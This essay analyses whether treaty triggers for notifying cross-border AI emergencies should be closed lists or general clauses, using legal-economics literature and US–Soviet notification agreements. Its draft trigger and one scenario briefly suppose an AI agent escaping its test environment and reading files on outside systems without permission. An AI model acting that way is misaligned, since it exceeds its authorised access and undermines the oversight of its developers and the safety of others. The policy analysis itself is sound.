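# Rules or standards for notifying rare and varied AI emergencies

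## What a notification trigger is, and how rules differ from standards

A notification duty is a legal obligation to tell others that something dangerous has happened. States already have this duty to each other for nuclear accidents that may send radiation across a border and for some disease outbreaks. Several researchers and policy institutes now want a similar duty for AI emergencies, meaning events that arise from the development, use or failure of AI and threaten severe harm across borders. Any such duty needs a trigger, which is the part of the text that defines which events a state must report.

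Suppose that a group of states has agreed to warn one another and has only the trigger left to write. One draft reads:

> A party shall notify the others when (a) anyone steals the weights of a frontier AI model; (b) an AI system attacks critical infrastructure in two or more states; or (c) an AI agent leaves its test environment and enters outside systems without permission. No other event triggers this duty.

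(Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever copies them has the model. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps on its own.) The rival draft reads:

> A party shall notify the others of any event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response.

The first draft is an enumerated trigger, a closed list of event types or thresholds. The second is a general clause, which covers any event that meets a broad description. Both draw on Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Its examples of what a warning should cover include stolen model weights and attacks on infrastructure, and a note defines an AI incident much as the second draft does.

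Suppose the AI systems routing payments for several banks begin to react to one another's errors, and wages and card payments stop in four countries. Under the general clause, the state where the trouble began almost certainly owes a warning. Under the list it owes nothing, because nobody has stolen a model, attacked a power station or broken out of a test, and this event is unlisted. Suppose instead that an agent leaves its test environment, enters a university's server, reads a few files and stops. Item (c) of the list covers this, so anyone can tell within a minute that the state must notify. Under the general clause, an official has to decide whether reading a few files "endangers life or property", and an official who would prefer to keep quiet can easily find a reason to.

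That official works for the notifier, the state or company that must decide whether to report. In a treaty the notifier is normally a state, but the news will usually start with a company. The developer's engineers see the event first, the developer tells its own government, and the government passes the warning abroad. For a channel between the United States and China, Karson and Koh suggest the State Department at the American end, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests frontier models. At the Chinese end they suggest the foreign ministry, working with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. (Their channel would be voluntary. A voluntary channel still needs some shared idea of what belongs in it.)

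Early warning gives the receiving state time to protect its own systems and helps it interpret events correctly. A government whose power grid is failing under an attack from a foreign AI system has to work out quickly whether the cause is an accident or a hostile act. Karson and Koh name misinterpretation and escalation as the dangers of having no dedicated channel. Chatham House, the London policy institute, adds a reason to settle the arrangements in advance, since clear protocols may keep one crisis from setting off further and worse ones.

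Some proposals include a trigger but don't discuss it in detail. An article published by Just Security, an online law and policy forum, calls for binding commitments among national AI safety institutes to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours "whenever an AI harm crosses borders". This general clause is very wide because it sets no minimum level of seriousness, so it might cover a chatbot's libel of a foreign citizen. It also applies only once harm has occurred, so it might exclude a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI incidents against a set of reporting criteria and found that gaps in the underlying definitions carry through to the triggers, which then systematically miss some kinds of harm.

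### When the law gets its content

Lawyers have long argued about this drafting choice, mostly in domestic law, under the names "rule" and "standard". Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes these two kinds of legal command only by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, while an authority settles the content of a standard afterwards, case by case. For example, a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour on an expressway is a rule, and a court applying it only has to find out how fast the car was going. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, so the court also has to decide how fast was too fast.

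Kaplow describes three stages of a law: somebody writes it, people decide how to act under it, and an authority applies it to what they did. Each stage takes effort, and how much depends on whether the law is a rule or a standard.

A rule takes lawmakers more work to write than a standard does. To set a speed limit of 55, somebody has to collect accident figures, weigh lost time against injuries and debate alternatives such as 50 and 60, whereas a ban on excessive speed takes one sentence to write. For a rule in a treaty on AI emergencies, the negotiators and their technical advisers would have to decide in advance which events deserve a warning and then persuade the other delegations.

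Once the law is in force, the people subject to it have to work out what it requires each time they make a decision. Under a rule they can look up the answer, but under a standard they have to study their own situation and predict how a court will later judge it. Some will hire a lawyer and others will guess. Wrong guesses lead some people to give up harmless activities for fear of a penalty, and others to go ahead with harmful ones because they believe nobody will object. Kaplow therefore expects conduct to follow the content of a rule more closely than that of a standard. A notifier who guesses wrong either raises a false alarm or stays silent when it should report. For example, the European Union's AI Act uses the phrase "serious harm to a person's health", but Gomez and colleagues point out that developers have no measurable threshold for seriousness.

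When a case reaches the authority, a standard again takes more work to apply than a rule, because the court must determine the content of the law as well as the facts, and the parties must argue about both. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, an encyclopedia entry that restates the argument, observes that a court's careful refinement of the law improves behaviour only as far as people could foresee it when they acted. A tribunal that spends a year weighing whether a developer should have raised the alarm may reach an excellent answer, but that answer doesn't help the developer's duty officer unless she could have predicted it on the night of the incident.

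### Common and rare chemicals

Kaplow's example of hazardous chemicals illustrates the trade-off between working out in advance what a law covers and working it out case by case. A government that wants to keep these chemicals out of the water supply can publish a list of substances that nobody may release, or it can forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave the courts to decide, after a spill, whether the substance was one. Before publishing the list, the government must study the candidate substances and judge what level of each is safe, whereas the general prohibition requires no studies until at least the first spill.

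Kaplow favours rules that specify in advance how dry-cleaning chemicals and automotive fluids may be disposed of, because many small businesses handle the same few substances in similar ways. The owner of a dry cleaner's is unlikely to be able to find out what a solvent does after it goes down the drain, and if every owner could, each would pay for the same study. Without a rule, inspectors and courts would also repeat the analysis in each enforcement case. A single study at the start, followed by a published instruction, avoids this repetition.

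Now suppose only a few firms use a chemical, each for a different purpose and in a different kind of plant. To write disposal rules in advance, the government would have to anticipate those purposes and plants, and most of what it wrote would never apply to anybody. It does better to forbid hazardous releases in general terms and then study any release that occurs. A rule takes extra work once, when the government writes it, and saves work every time someone uses it, which may be daily or never. The choice therefore depends on how often similar cases recur, which Kaplow calls frequency.

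On this reasoning, an AI emergency resembles the rare chemical. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), a paper on how governments should prepare, says that AI fails in unpredictable ways and that new capabilities can emerge abruptly. It also reports that the danger thresholds developers publish for their own models differ substantially between companies, so developers asked to list what should trigger a notification would probably give different lists.

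The example depends on the competence of the person who has to obey, as well as on frequency. The dry cleaner gets a rule partly because he cannot do the chemistry. A frontier AI developer, or the government agency that oversees it, can study its own accident better than any treaty drafter could have done years earlier, which also favours a standard. But time pressure favours a rule. A firm with an unusual solvent to get rid of can take a month to investigate, while a notifier may have only hours, which makes an answer worked out beforehand more valuable.

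### Timing and detail

Critics often call rules rigid and narrow. *Rules and Standards in International Law* (Bodansky, 2003) gives the usual examples. A flat speed limit applies even to an ambulance, and a ban on cars in a park doesn't cover motorcycles, which are just as objectionable there. A judge applying a standard could consider the whole situation and decide both cases correctly.

Kaplow thinks this complaint confuses when the law gets its content with how much detail it contains, meaning how finely it distinguishes kinds of conduct. A legislature can exempt ambulances from the speed limit and add motorcycles to the park ban, and each law will still be a rule, only a longer one. Standards vary in detail too. In an ordinary negligence case over a modest sum, nobody commissions a stack of expert reports, though people who think of standards as subtle tend to picture a judge with unlimited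 time. And a jury asked to work out a person's taxes from first principles would produce something much cruder than the tax code, which is an enormous rule.

A trigger can therefore take any of four forms. The wordings here are invented:

| | Content settled in advance (rule) | Content settled afterwards (standard) |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | Report every theft of a frontier model's weights. | Report every serious AI emergency. |
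| **Complex** | Report a theft of weights if the model scored above a stated level on a named test of hacking skill, unless the developer recovered every copy within 12 hours. | Report every AI emergency that is serious in view of the number of people at risk, the chance of undoing the damage, the likely spread abroad and the developer's remaining control. |

Comparing the simple rule with the complex standard suggests that standards draw finer distinctions than rules, while comparing the complex rule with the simple standard suggests the opposite. Neither comparison isolates the effect of timing, because the rule and the standard also differ in how detailed they are.

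Detailed rules can be a burden, but sometimes only to a few people. Kaplow imagines an elaborate set of rules on the routes that lorries may take with hazardous cargo. Most drivers never carry any, so they can ignore the rules, while the few hauliers who carry it regularly learn them. Few companies build frontier AI models, so a long technical trigger might likewise burden few people. Kaplow also says that self-reporting works well where the people under the law can learn the facts much more easily than the government can, which fits a developer that holds the logs of its own system. But he warns that when a reporting law becomes more detailed, some people will gather information only to decide how best to report, and not to behave any better. After a model is stolen, for example, the engineers who should be tracing the thief may instead be checking whether the model meets a test named in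 the rule.

Distinguishing timing from detail only partly answers the critics' complaint. Legislators can write an exception for ambulances because they know about ambulances, but they cannot list an event that nobody has thought of, and such events are a large part of the worry about AI. Kaplow points out that lawmakers can revise a rule when they learn something new, as they constantly do with taxes, and that the rule still gives valuable guidance in the meantime. This reasonably answers the complaint for later emergencies of a given kind, but not for the first one.

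Most laws mix the two forms. Kaplow treats the difference as a matter of degree. A legislature may supply a partial list or name the criteria that a court should use, and either step makes the law more like a rule. (The complex standard in the table is already somewhat rule-like.) How a law works also depends on more than its wording. If everyone knows that the courts will follow a recent government study of dangerous substances, a ban on "hazardous" releases works almost exactly as a list would. Precedent has a similar effect. Once a tribunal has decided a case and announced how it will treat the next one, that part of the standard has become a rule. Bodansky describes how rules can also become more like standards, as they gain exceptions that call for judgement.

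An enumerated trigger is not quite the same as a rule, because an entry on the list can itself contain a standard. Item (b) in the first draft treaty refers to "critical infrastructure". Although the list is closed, a notifier may still wonder whether a regional payroll company counts, and somebody will have to decide later what the term covers. Likewise, a general clause can become more like a rule if the parties publish, along with the treaty, worked examples of events that they all agree to report.

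### What changes between states

Kaplow's analysis concerns legal systems in which one body makes the law and an independent adjudicator applies it to what people have done. For example, a court reviews a driver's speed. A treaty may offer no such adjudicator. Bodansky observes that states usually make international law, are subject to it and interpret it themselves, although independent bodies hear disputes in some areas, such as trade and human rights. In the example of the payments that stopped in four countries, the notifier might decide, after some thought, that the event did not call for a "large-scale response". If no tribunal ever examines that decision, the notifier has defined the standard to suit itself.

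Bodansky also describes how this double role divides a state's preferences. The state wants rules to bind others but standards to preserve its own freedom of action. He regards rules as essential where each side will act only if it can count on the other to do the same, as in arms control, because each must know exactly what the other has promised. Distrustful states have a further reason to like a list, because they can more easily check whether the other side has kept to it.

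The comparison of costs also assumes that the rule and the standard have the same content. The legislature picks 55 because courts would have started to call driving excessive at roughly that speed, so the only open question is who should decide the limit, and when. Negotiators cannot assume this, because states mostly make law by consensus and the form of a text affects what they will accept. Bodansky's examples come from environmental treaties. The principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" got into the United Nations climate convention because it had no agreed meaning and every delegation could reconcile it with its own position. A definite formula for sharing the burden, such as equal emissions per person, would have failed. Precise rules can also win consensus if they demand little enough. An early protocol on sulphur pollution required a cut of 30 per cent, which was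 clear but weak enough for most states to accept.

Delegations working on AI emergencies could be in the same position, weighing a list of three narrow entries against a clause that might cover three events or three hundred, depending on who reads it. The list would be cheaper to apply, but partly because it would leave out some events, and a comparison of legal costs cannot measure the value of the missing warnings.

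## How rarity and variety change the cost of writing a trigger

A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply, so it is worth writing only if people will apply it often enough. How often they apply it depends on how similar the events are. Kaplow counts two events as repetitions only if they are alike enough for the law to treat them the same way. Courts hear many negligence cases, for instance, but some arise from situations so peculiar that nobody would have expected them. A legislator who looked only at the total number of cases might write a code of careful conduct with an entry for every situation, and many of the entries would never apply.

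A thousand AI incidents a year would justify a list if they fell into ten recurring kinds, but probably not if they fell into nine hundred. Whether a list is justified also depends on what has to be decided about each event. A negligence court has to decide how much care a particular driver or surgeon owed, so small differences in the circumstances matter. Someone applying a notification trigger only has to decide whether to send a warning, and two thefts of model weights can both deserve one even if the methods and culprits differ. A trigger can therefore use broader categories than a code of negligence could, and events in each category will recur more often. But a category as broad as "any dangerous misuse of a model" would turn the trigger back into a vague standard.

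### A break-even test

Kaplow's reasoning can be turned into a simple test. (The formula and the numbers below are an illustration and do not come from him.) The parties to a treaty pay once for each type of event that they specify, and the payment covers both technical study and negotiation. After that, every decision about an event of that type takes less staff time and legal advice than it would under a standard. These savings arrive over many years and stop when the type goes out of date. A rule for one type of event is worth writing if

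> (decisions per year × saving per decision) ÷ (discount rate + yearly rate at which the type goes out of date) > cost of writing the rule

Dividing a yearly saving by the sum of the discount rate and the yearly rate at which the rule goes out of date gives the saving's value today. If those rates are 5% and 20%, the divisor is 0.25, so saving $1 a year is worth $4 now. If each decision under the rule saves $100,000, one decision a year is worth $400,000 now. A rule for one type of emergency that costs $2 million to write therefore breaks even at five decisions a year.

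The result is sensitive to every one of these guesses:

| Change to the assumptions | Decisions per year needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| The type never goes out of date | 1 |
| Types go out of date at 50% a year | 11 |
| Writing the rule costs $10 million | 25 |
| Each decision saves only $10,000 | 50 |

Variety matters as much as rarity. If five emergencies occur each year and all are of one type, the savings from having a rule just cover the $2 million cost of writing it. If the five are spread evenly over 100 types, each type occurs on average once in 20 years. Specifying all 100 types costs $200 million, but the savings are still worth $2 million because there are still only five decisions a year. Merging the 100 types into 20 broader ones would reduce the cost to $40 million, which is still 20 times the savings. On these numbers, the parties should write a general clause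 and decide how it applies when an emergency occurs.

Other economists made parts of this argument before Kaplow and extended it after him. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, proposed that legislatures choose between rules and standards by their total cost, and predicted that rules would be more common where conduct is uniform. They also observed that lawmakers must revise their laws more often when conditions change. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, describes this as variety over time. A manufacturer who leaves out an expensive safety device may be acting reasonably this year but carelessly next year, once the device is cheap. A rule that excuses the omission will then be wrong until lawmakers amend it, while a standard that requires every cost-justified precaution is right in both years. A treaty entry that refers to a named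 test of hacking skill could go out of date in the same way, once every new model passes the test.

Fon and Parisi (2004), in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, which they later published as *On the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules* (2007), put these considerations into one model. They treat the amount of detail in a law, *s*, as a quantity that lawmakers can raise or lower, and look for the amount that gives the largest value of

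> N × V(s) − F(s) − N × C(s)

Here *N* is the number of times the law is applied, *V* is its value on each occasion, *F* is the cost of writing it and *C* is the cost of adjudicating one case. More detail raises *V*, because the law is more useful to the people who follow it, and lowers *C*, but it also raises *F*. Lawmakers should add detail until the cost of writing the last addition equals its total benefit over all *N* applications. If *N* rises, each addition has a larger total benefit, so the best law is more detailed, which agrees with Kaplow. If the law goes out of date faster, each addition is worth less, so the best law is less detailed.

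In the model, complexity has no definite effect on the choice between a detailed law and a vague one, because it makes the first harder to write and the second harder to apply. Which matters more depends on the field. Complexity alone is therefore not a reason to reject a list, though people often say AI is too complex for one. Rapid change is a better reason for a general clause, but in a booming field the number of cases may rise too, and then the overall effect is again indefinite. AI may be such a field. If incidents become twice as common while types go out of date at 50% a year instead of 20%, the break-even point in the illustration rises from five decisions to 11, so the doubling in incidents doesn't quite offset the faster change.

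Fon and Parisi look for support in European civil codes by counting their provisions. The French code of 1804 has 387 articles on contracts and sales but only five on torts, the law of wrongful injury. The German code of 1900 has 30 sections on torts, and a draft European code of 2004 has 62. They argue that the industrial revolution kept producing new kinds of accident, which would have made detailed rules obsolete, and that the codes became more detailed as change slowed. The counts fit this explanation only loosely. France had industrialised very little by 1804. Fon and Parisi also say that the law of agency (acting on another person's behalf) became more detailed as commerce became more stable, but the French code had 26 provisions on it and the draft Israeli code of 2004 has 14. They call the evidence anecdotal, and the model's conclusions rest mainly on its assumptions.

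The assumed cost of $2 million per type might be far too low for a treaty between rival states, even if the technical study were cheap, because the states must also agree on the wording. Fon and Parisi include the difficulty of legislating, such as the need to bargain for consensus, and conclude that greater difficulty calls for less detail. Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), similarly divides the cost of writing a rule into the costs of gathering information and securing agreement. Agreement costs more when the participants are numerous and have divergent values, so he expects groups of lawmakers to prefer open-ended wording, especially if fewer people will interpret it later. Negotiators may also have a worse reason to prefer vague wording. Kaplow notes that regulators may care more about their own costs than about the costs they impose on others, and a delegation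 that signs a general clause leaves the difficult decisions to somebody else.

### Screening alarms

A notifier has to apply the trigger to every event that might be an emergency, including those that turn out to be nothing. The calculation so far assumed only five decisions a year, one for each actual emergency. Kaplow similarly points out that a law may guide many people every day even though few cases under it are ever reported.

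Suppose that engineers and officials examine 200 alarms for each real emergency. A type of emergency that occurs once in 20 years then requires ten decisions a year, which is twice the break-even number, so a rule that costs $2 million to draft saves $4 million. All 100 types together require 1,000 decisions a year, and their rules cost $200 million to draft and save $400 million. The same set of rules that looked far too expensive now saves twice what it costs, although emergencies are no more frequent than before.

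This reversal is uncertain because it assumes that a rule saves as much on an alarm as on an emergency. At ten decisions a year, the rule breaks even only if it saves at least $50,000 each time. It saves almost nothing on an alarm that an engineer can dismiss in five minutes under either trigger. It saves much more on difficult alarms that would otherwise occupy lawyers and senior officials for a day or more, but there may be few of these. A long list also takes longer to search. Diver warns that added precision may eventually reduce compliance, when people find it too hard to locate the provision that applies to them.

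A notifier can also avoid much of this work without a list in the treaty, by giving its own staff a checklist for sorting alarms under the general clause. Diver distinguishes between "external" rules, which an agency addresses to the public, and "internal" rules, which it addresses to the officials who enforce them. He observes that an internal rule sometimes contradicts the external one. If a treaty told states to report every serious emergency, and a ministry told its duty officers to report only those that foreigners were likely to discover, the ministry would screen alarms efficiently but other states would get few warnings. Frequent screening is therefore a good reason for somebody to write a rule, but the reason to put that rule in the treaty is that other states can then read it.

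### High stakes

Staff time and legal fees are small compared with what a warning might be worth. Suppose a rule for one type of event has an expected benefit of $100 million each time such an event occurs, perhaps because it raises the chance of a timely warning worth $1 billion by ten percentage points. If the event occurs once in 20 years, the benefit averages $5 million a year, which is worth $20 million today. Ignoring the cost of false alarms, the parties could then spend ten times the original $2 million on drafting and still break even. Even a benefit of $10 million per event would cover the original $2 million.

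Kaplow's argument for using standards in rare cases is therefore weakest when each case is very serious. In his example of an unusual chemical, a general prohibition is useful mainly because it avoids wasted study. An AI emergency could do so much damage that the cost of studying it in advance would hardly matter.

However, the benefit depends on the rule producing warnings that the standard would not have produced. If a notifier would have reported the theft of a model anyway, listing theft gains only the small administrative saving. High stakes also make omissions more harmful. Diver expects policymakers to favour "highly flexible or intricate" formulas where misclassification does great harm, and his examples include the death penalty and free speech. Here, an intricate formula would be a very long list, and a flexible one would be a general clause. A short list is the least suitable form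 unless the drafters are confident that it contains nearly everything important. At $100 million per event, all 100 types would be worth specifying, because the $2 billion in benefits would far exceed the $200 million cost. But the drafters would first have to think of all 100, and a larger budget would help them do that only up to a point.

### Waiting for precedent

A standard might avoid this problem, since it covers the unexpected event now and can acquire rules through precedent. But Korobkin adds that it acquires a rule only when later courts treat the first ruling as having settled the question. Suppose a law requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments, and a court rules that an apartment without heating is not habitable. If later courts consider the question afresh and agree, the law is still a standard, even though the courts apply it consistently.

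Kaplow doubts that waiting for precedents is usually a good way to make rules. Somebody eventually has to work out the answer, so waiting only postpones the effort and leaves everyone without guidance in the meantime. The main advantage of waiting is that lawmakers may learn something, but a single case provides only one data point, and a study could provide more information sooner. He points out that some important legal questions stay open for decades after lawyers have identified them, and that courts often know little more when they finally answer them than they did at the start.

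Precedent develops even more slowly when cases are rare. With five emergencies a year spread over 100 types, the first emergency of a given type takes 20 years to arrive on average. If 20% of types go out of date each year, a type lasts five years on average, so about four in five would go out of date before producing an emergency to rule on. Some emergencies of the remaining types would never reach a tribunal, because the treaty provides none or because the notifier concealed what happened. A tribunal could speed up precedent by giving broad reasons that cover several types, but broad reasons leave more room for dispute in the next case.

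The parties can interpret the trigger themselves instead of waiting for a court. Kaplow notes that less authoritative interpretations, such as public statements by an enforcement agency, also guide later behaviour. States could meet once a year, review recent incidents and near misses, and publish their agreed view of which ones deserved a warning. Near misses are more common than emergencies, so they would supply more examples. The meetings would cost money and could end in disagreement, but they would give notifiers some guidance before the first disaster.

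*Real Options Theory for Law Makers* also offers some support for this approach from the economics of timing. It treats imprecision as a form of flexibility that is valuable in itself. In fields with rapid innovation, lawmakers can gain by delaying a law until they know more, but a less precise law needs less delay. For AI emergencies, this suggests adopting a general clause early and adding the detailed entries once there is more experience to base them on. If states waited for a good list before adopting a treaty, they would have no duty to warn one another in the meantime.

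### Unlisted events and withheld notices

A trigger that takes little work to write is not worth having if it fails to produce the warnings. Diver's main example shows how either a precise rule or a vague one can fail. An aviation authority wants airline pilots to retire when the danger of keeping them in the cockpit outweighs the cost of replacing them. It can forbid anyone to fly a commercial airliner after their sixtieth birthday, or it can forbid flying by anyone who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". The age limit is clear, but it grounds healthy pilots of 61 and may leave a dangerous pilot of 55 in the air. The other wording matches the authority's purpose, but doctors, airlines and pilots will disagree about what it means, and some will get it wrong. Diver calls the mistakes built into a rule "errors of misspecification" and mistakes in applying a vague one "errors of misapplication".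 More precise wording may replace errors of misapplication with errors of misspecification.

With a closed list of AI emergencies, the typical mistake of specification is to leave out an event, such as the failure of payment systems in four countries that no entry in the sample treaty covered. With a standard, the typical mistake is that the notifier fails to give a warning it owed, either because its officials honestly misjudged the event or because the wording gave them an excuse to say nothing. Notifiers can withhold notices under a list too, but they have less room to argue when the event is listed.

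The two forms can be compared by the share of emergencies that each one misses. Call the share of emergencies that fall outside the list *u*. The list misses all of these, plus the withheld notices among the events that it does cover. If notifiers withhold 10% of the notices they owe under the list and 40% of those they owe under the standard, the list misses fewer emergencies when

> u + 0.10 × (1 − u) < 0.40

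which means that *u* must be below one third. For example, if 20 of every 100 emergencies are unlisted, the list misses those 20 and another eight through withheld notices, or 28 in all, compared with 40 under the standard. If 50 are unlisted, the list misses 55.

Other rates of withholding move the threshold a long way:

| Notices withheld under the list | Notices withheld under the standard | The list misses fewer emergencies if the unlisted share is below |
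|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 40% | 33% |
| 10% | 60% | 56% |
| 30% | 40% | 14% |

A list is therefore most attractive when notifiers would exploit a vague clause but comply with a clear one. If they would withhold just as many notices under either form, the list has no advantage to make up for the events it omits. Rates of withholding are hard to estimate because successfully hidden events leave no record.

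The unlisted share of emergencies will also grow if nobody updates the list. Suppose, optimistically, that the list covers every kind of emergency when the treaty is signed. If 20% of those kinds go out of date each year and equally common new ones replace them, about a third of emergencies will be unlisted after two years. The list would then have lost its advantage in the main example. Adding an entry could easily take longer than two years if every party must consent to an amendment.

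Counting emergencies also gives them all equal weight. Drafters will presumably list the dangers that worry them most, so a list that misses a third of all emergencies might miss much less than a third of the total harm. But the receiving state has probably not prepared for an event that the drafters never imagined, so a warning about it may be more useful.

Diver's advice on choosing between the two kinds of mistake is hard to apply here. He expects highly transparent rules for offences that people can easily conceal, such as overfishing or the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals. A developer can conceal many AI incidents at least as easily, because the only evidence may be logs on its own computers. But misclassifying an AI emergency also has serious consequences, and for such mistakes he recommends flexibility or intricate detail. His advice therefore supports both a clear list and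 a rule that covers more than a short list can. The choice depends on how often notifiers withhold reports and what share of emergencies the list omits, so making it requires evidence about how notifiers behave.

Needless notices have a cost too. Under a list, a state may have to report a harmless event because it matches an entry, like the agent that read a few files on a university's server, while under a standard, a nervous official may report anything that could later look serious. Suppose a missed emergency costs $100 million and a needless notice costs $1 million in investigation and alarm. With five emergencies a year and 20% of them unlisted, the list in the main example misses 1.4 a year and the standard misses two, so the list saves $60 million a year. It could produce 60 more needless notices a year than the standard before losing its advantage. The true limit is probably lower,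 because a foreign ministry that received a false alarm every week would soon stop treating notices as urgent.

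## US–Soviet agreements on missile launches and nuclear accidents

The withholding rates in that comparison were invented, but two real notification duties give some idea of when a state will report information it would rather withhold. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to both duties toward each other, and Russia inherited them. One is very close to a pure rule, and the other is mostly a standard.

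### The terms

The *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988), published by the US State Department, covers long-range ballistic missiles launched from land or from submarines. It requires each side to announce "any launch of a strategic ballistic missile" at least 24 hours ahead. The notice must give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the payload will come down. It stays valid for four days, so a briefly delayed launch needs no second notice, and neither does a cancelled one. For a submarine launch, the notice need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean, presumably because no navy wants to reveal where its submarines are.

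Article 2 of the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war requires each side to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". Article 3 applies the same test of risk when missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference. For other unexplained nuclear incidents, Article 5 lets a party inform the other or ask for information when it thinks this is warranted. The agreement doesn't define a risk of war or specify what a notice must contain.

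It does contain one rule, in Article 4, which requires notice of any planned missile launch that will leave national territory in the direction of the other country. The rule didn't cover tests that stayed inside the country or flew in another direction. A 1972 agreement on naval incidents required warnings to ships and aircraft about hazards on the high seas, but the country giving the warning didn't have to say that the hazard was a missile. The State Department's history gives these gaps as the background to the 1988 agreement. Closing them took 17 years, although the last step was quick. According to a statement in the Reagan Library (1988), the two sides already had very similar wording in their draft of a larger arms treaty, so in mid-May the Americans suggested signing that part separately. The ministers signed it on 31 May.

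In 1976 the two governments also tried to make the 1971 standard easier to use, with a secret protocol that gave each of six situations a coded message for the hotline between the two capitals. The protocol is attached to a Pentagon memorandum by Drennon (1977), *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis*. "ATOM 111", for example, meant that there had been an accidental or unexplained incident with a possible detonation, and "ATOM 222" meant that unidentified objects had appeared on a warning system and the sender wanted urgent clarification. Each side held the full text behind every code, which saved transmission time.

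The protocol set the content of notices in advance but was much less specific about when a side had to send one. For example, "ATOM 444" covers a failed launch in which a missile without a nuclear weapon strays abroad. The launching side sends it only if it judges that the other side could misinterpret the event and that a notice is warranted. So although the protocol is an enumerated list, its entries are still standards.

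### How often the two sides have used them

There seems to be no public count of notices under either agreement. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes the offices in Washington and Moscow that carry the launch notices. It gives the American office's message counts for 2017 to 2022 but does not list the 1988 launch agreement separately. The closest figure is for the Hague Code of Conduct, under which more than 100 states promise to announce missile and space launches. The American office sent between 31 and 114 messages a year under that code. In its first year, the office exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow under the launch agreement and a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The launch agreement's share is unknown, but launches are clearly routine, since both sides test missiles and train crews.

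There is much less public evidence of notices under the 1971 duty. The agreement makes the hotline the main channel for urgent notices, and Drennon reported in 1977 that the two governments had used the line "infrequently" since the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, so they could have sent only a few accident notices in the first years. Records of later notices may exist in closed files. The protocol itself may have stayed entirely secret until a presidential library released it in 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

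Launch notices appear to have continued in 2026, even though New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, expired in February. The 1988 agreement doesn't depend on that treaty. In May, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that both sides were still complying, because neither had accused the other of stopping. A Russian statement in August is more direct evidence. When the United States and 40 other states called for 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches, Russia's foreign ministry rejected the appeal but said that Russia already sends such notices to the United States on a mutual basis, according to the state outlet RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

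### Verification

The inference from a lack of accusations is reasonable for launches because they are so hard to hide. Satellites pick up the heat of the rocket and radars follow the missile. If Russia launched one without notice, Washington would soon know that it had flown and that Russia had broken the agreement. Suppose that the United States detects 90% of launches and that Russia hid one every year. The chance that ten years would pass without a single detection is one in ten billion. (Washington might detect a breach and choose to keep quiet about it, but probably not every time.)

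Suppose Russia hides one nuclear accident a year and the United States learns of only 10% of them. The United States would then have about a 35% chance of detecting none in ten years. A decade without a detected violation is therefore strong evidence that both sides are keeping the 1988 agreement on missile launches, but very weak evidence that they are keeping the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents.

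Verification has two parts, since the other side must establish both that the event occurred and that the notifier owed a notice. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that silence will be exposed as a breach. A self-interested notifier stays silent if

> cost of reporting > chance of exposure × cost of being exposed

If reporting costs the notifier $10 million in embarrassment and lost secrets, and exposure would cost it $50 million, it reports only when the chance of exposure is above 20%. The table uses invented probabilities:

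| Event and trigger | Rival detects the event | Rival can show that notice was owed | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launch, on a list | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Missile launch, under a general clause | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| False alarm in a warning system, on a list | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| False alarm, under a general clause | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The notifier reports only the listed launch. Listing changes the decision for an event the rival can see, because it removes the argument over whether anyone owed a notice. That argument seldom arises over an event the rival will probably never see. If exposure cost $200 million instead, the notifier would report whenever the chance of exposure was above 5%. It would then report launches under either trigger, but false alarms only if they were listed.

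However, exposure deters violations only if it has consequences, and some launch notices have lapsed even though other countries could see it. Russia began sending notices under the Hague Code in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining among other things that the United States wasn't complying. The United States began sending its own in 2010. India and Pakistan have had a launch agreement since 2005, with 72 hours' notice, and Alberque and colleagues report that each has complained about missing notices from the other. A list made these failures easy to point out but didn't prevent them. The US–Russian agreement has lasted better, perhaps because both countries keep forces ready to answer an attack within minutes and need to know when a missile is only a test.

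### Judging one's own case

The 20% in the table represents the difficulty of proving that vague wording required a notifier to give notice. A court could reduce that difficulty by deciding a few cases, but under the 1971 agreement the parties only consult each other about disputes, and no court hears them.

Kaplow also favours rules for a reason separate from his comparison of costs, because they limit officials' discretion and so their chances to abuse it. This worry is stronger for the 1971 agreement, because the state that had the accident decides whether it "could create a risk". Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, describe legal arrangements by how binding and precise they are and how far states delegate interpretation to third parties. They think precision matters more between states than in domestic law, where courts can define a phrase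 like "due care" and a legislature can overturn a bad reading.

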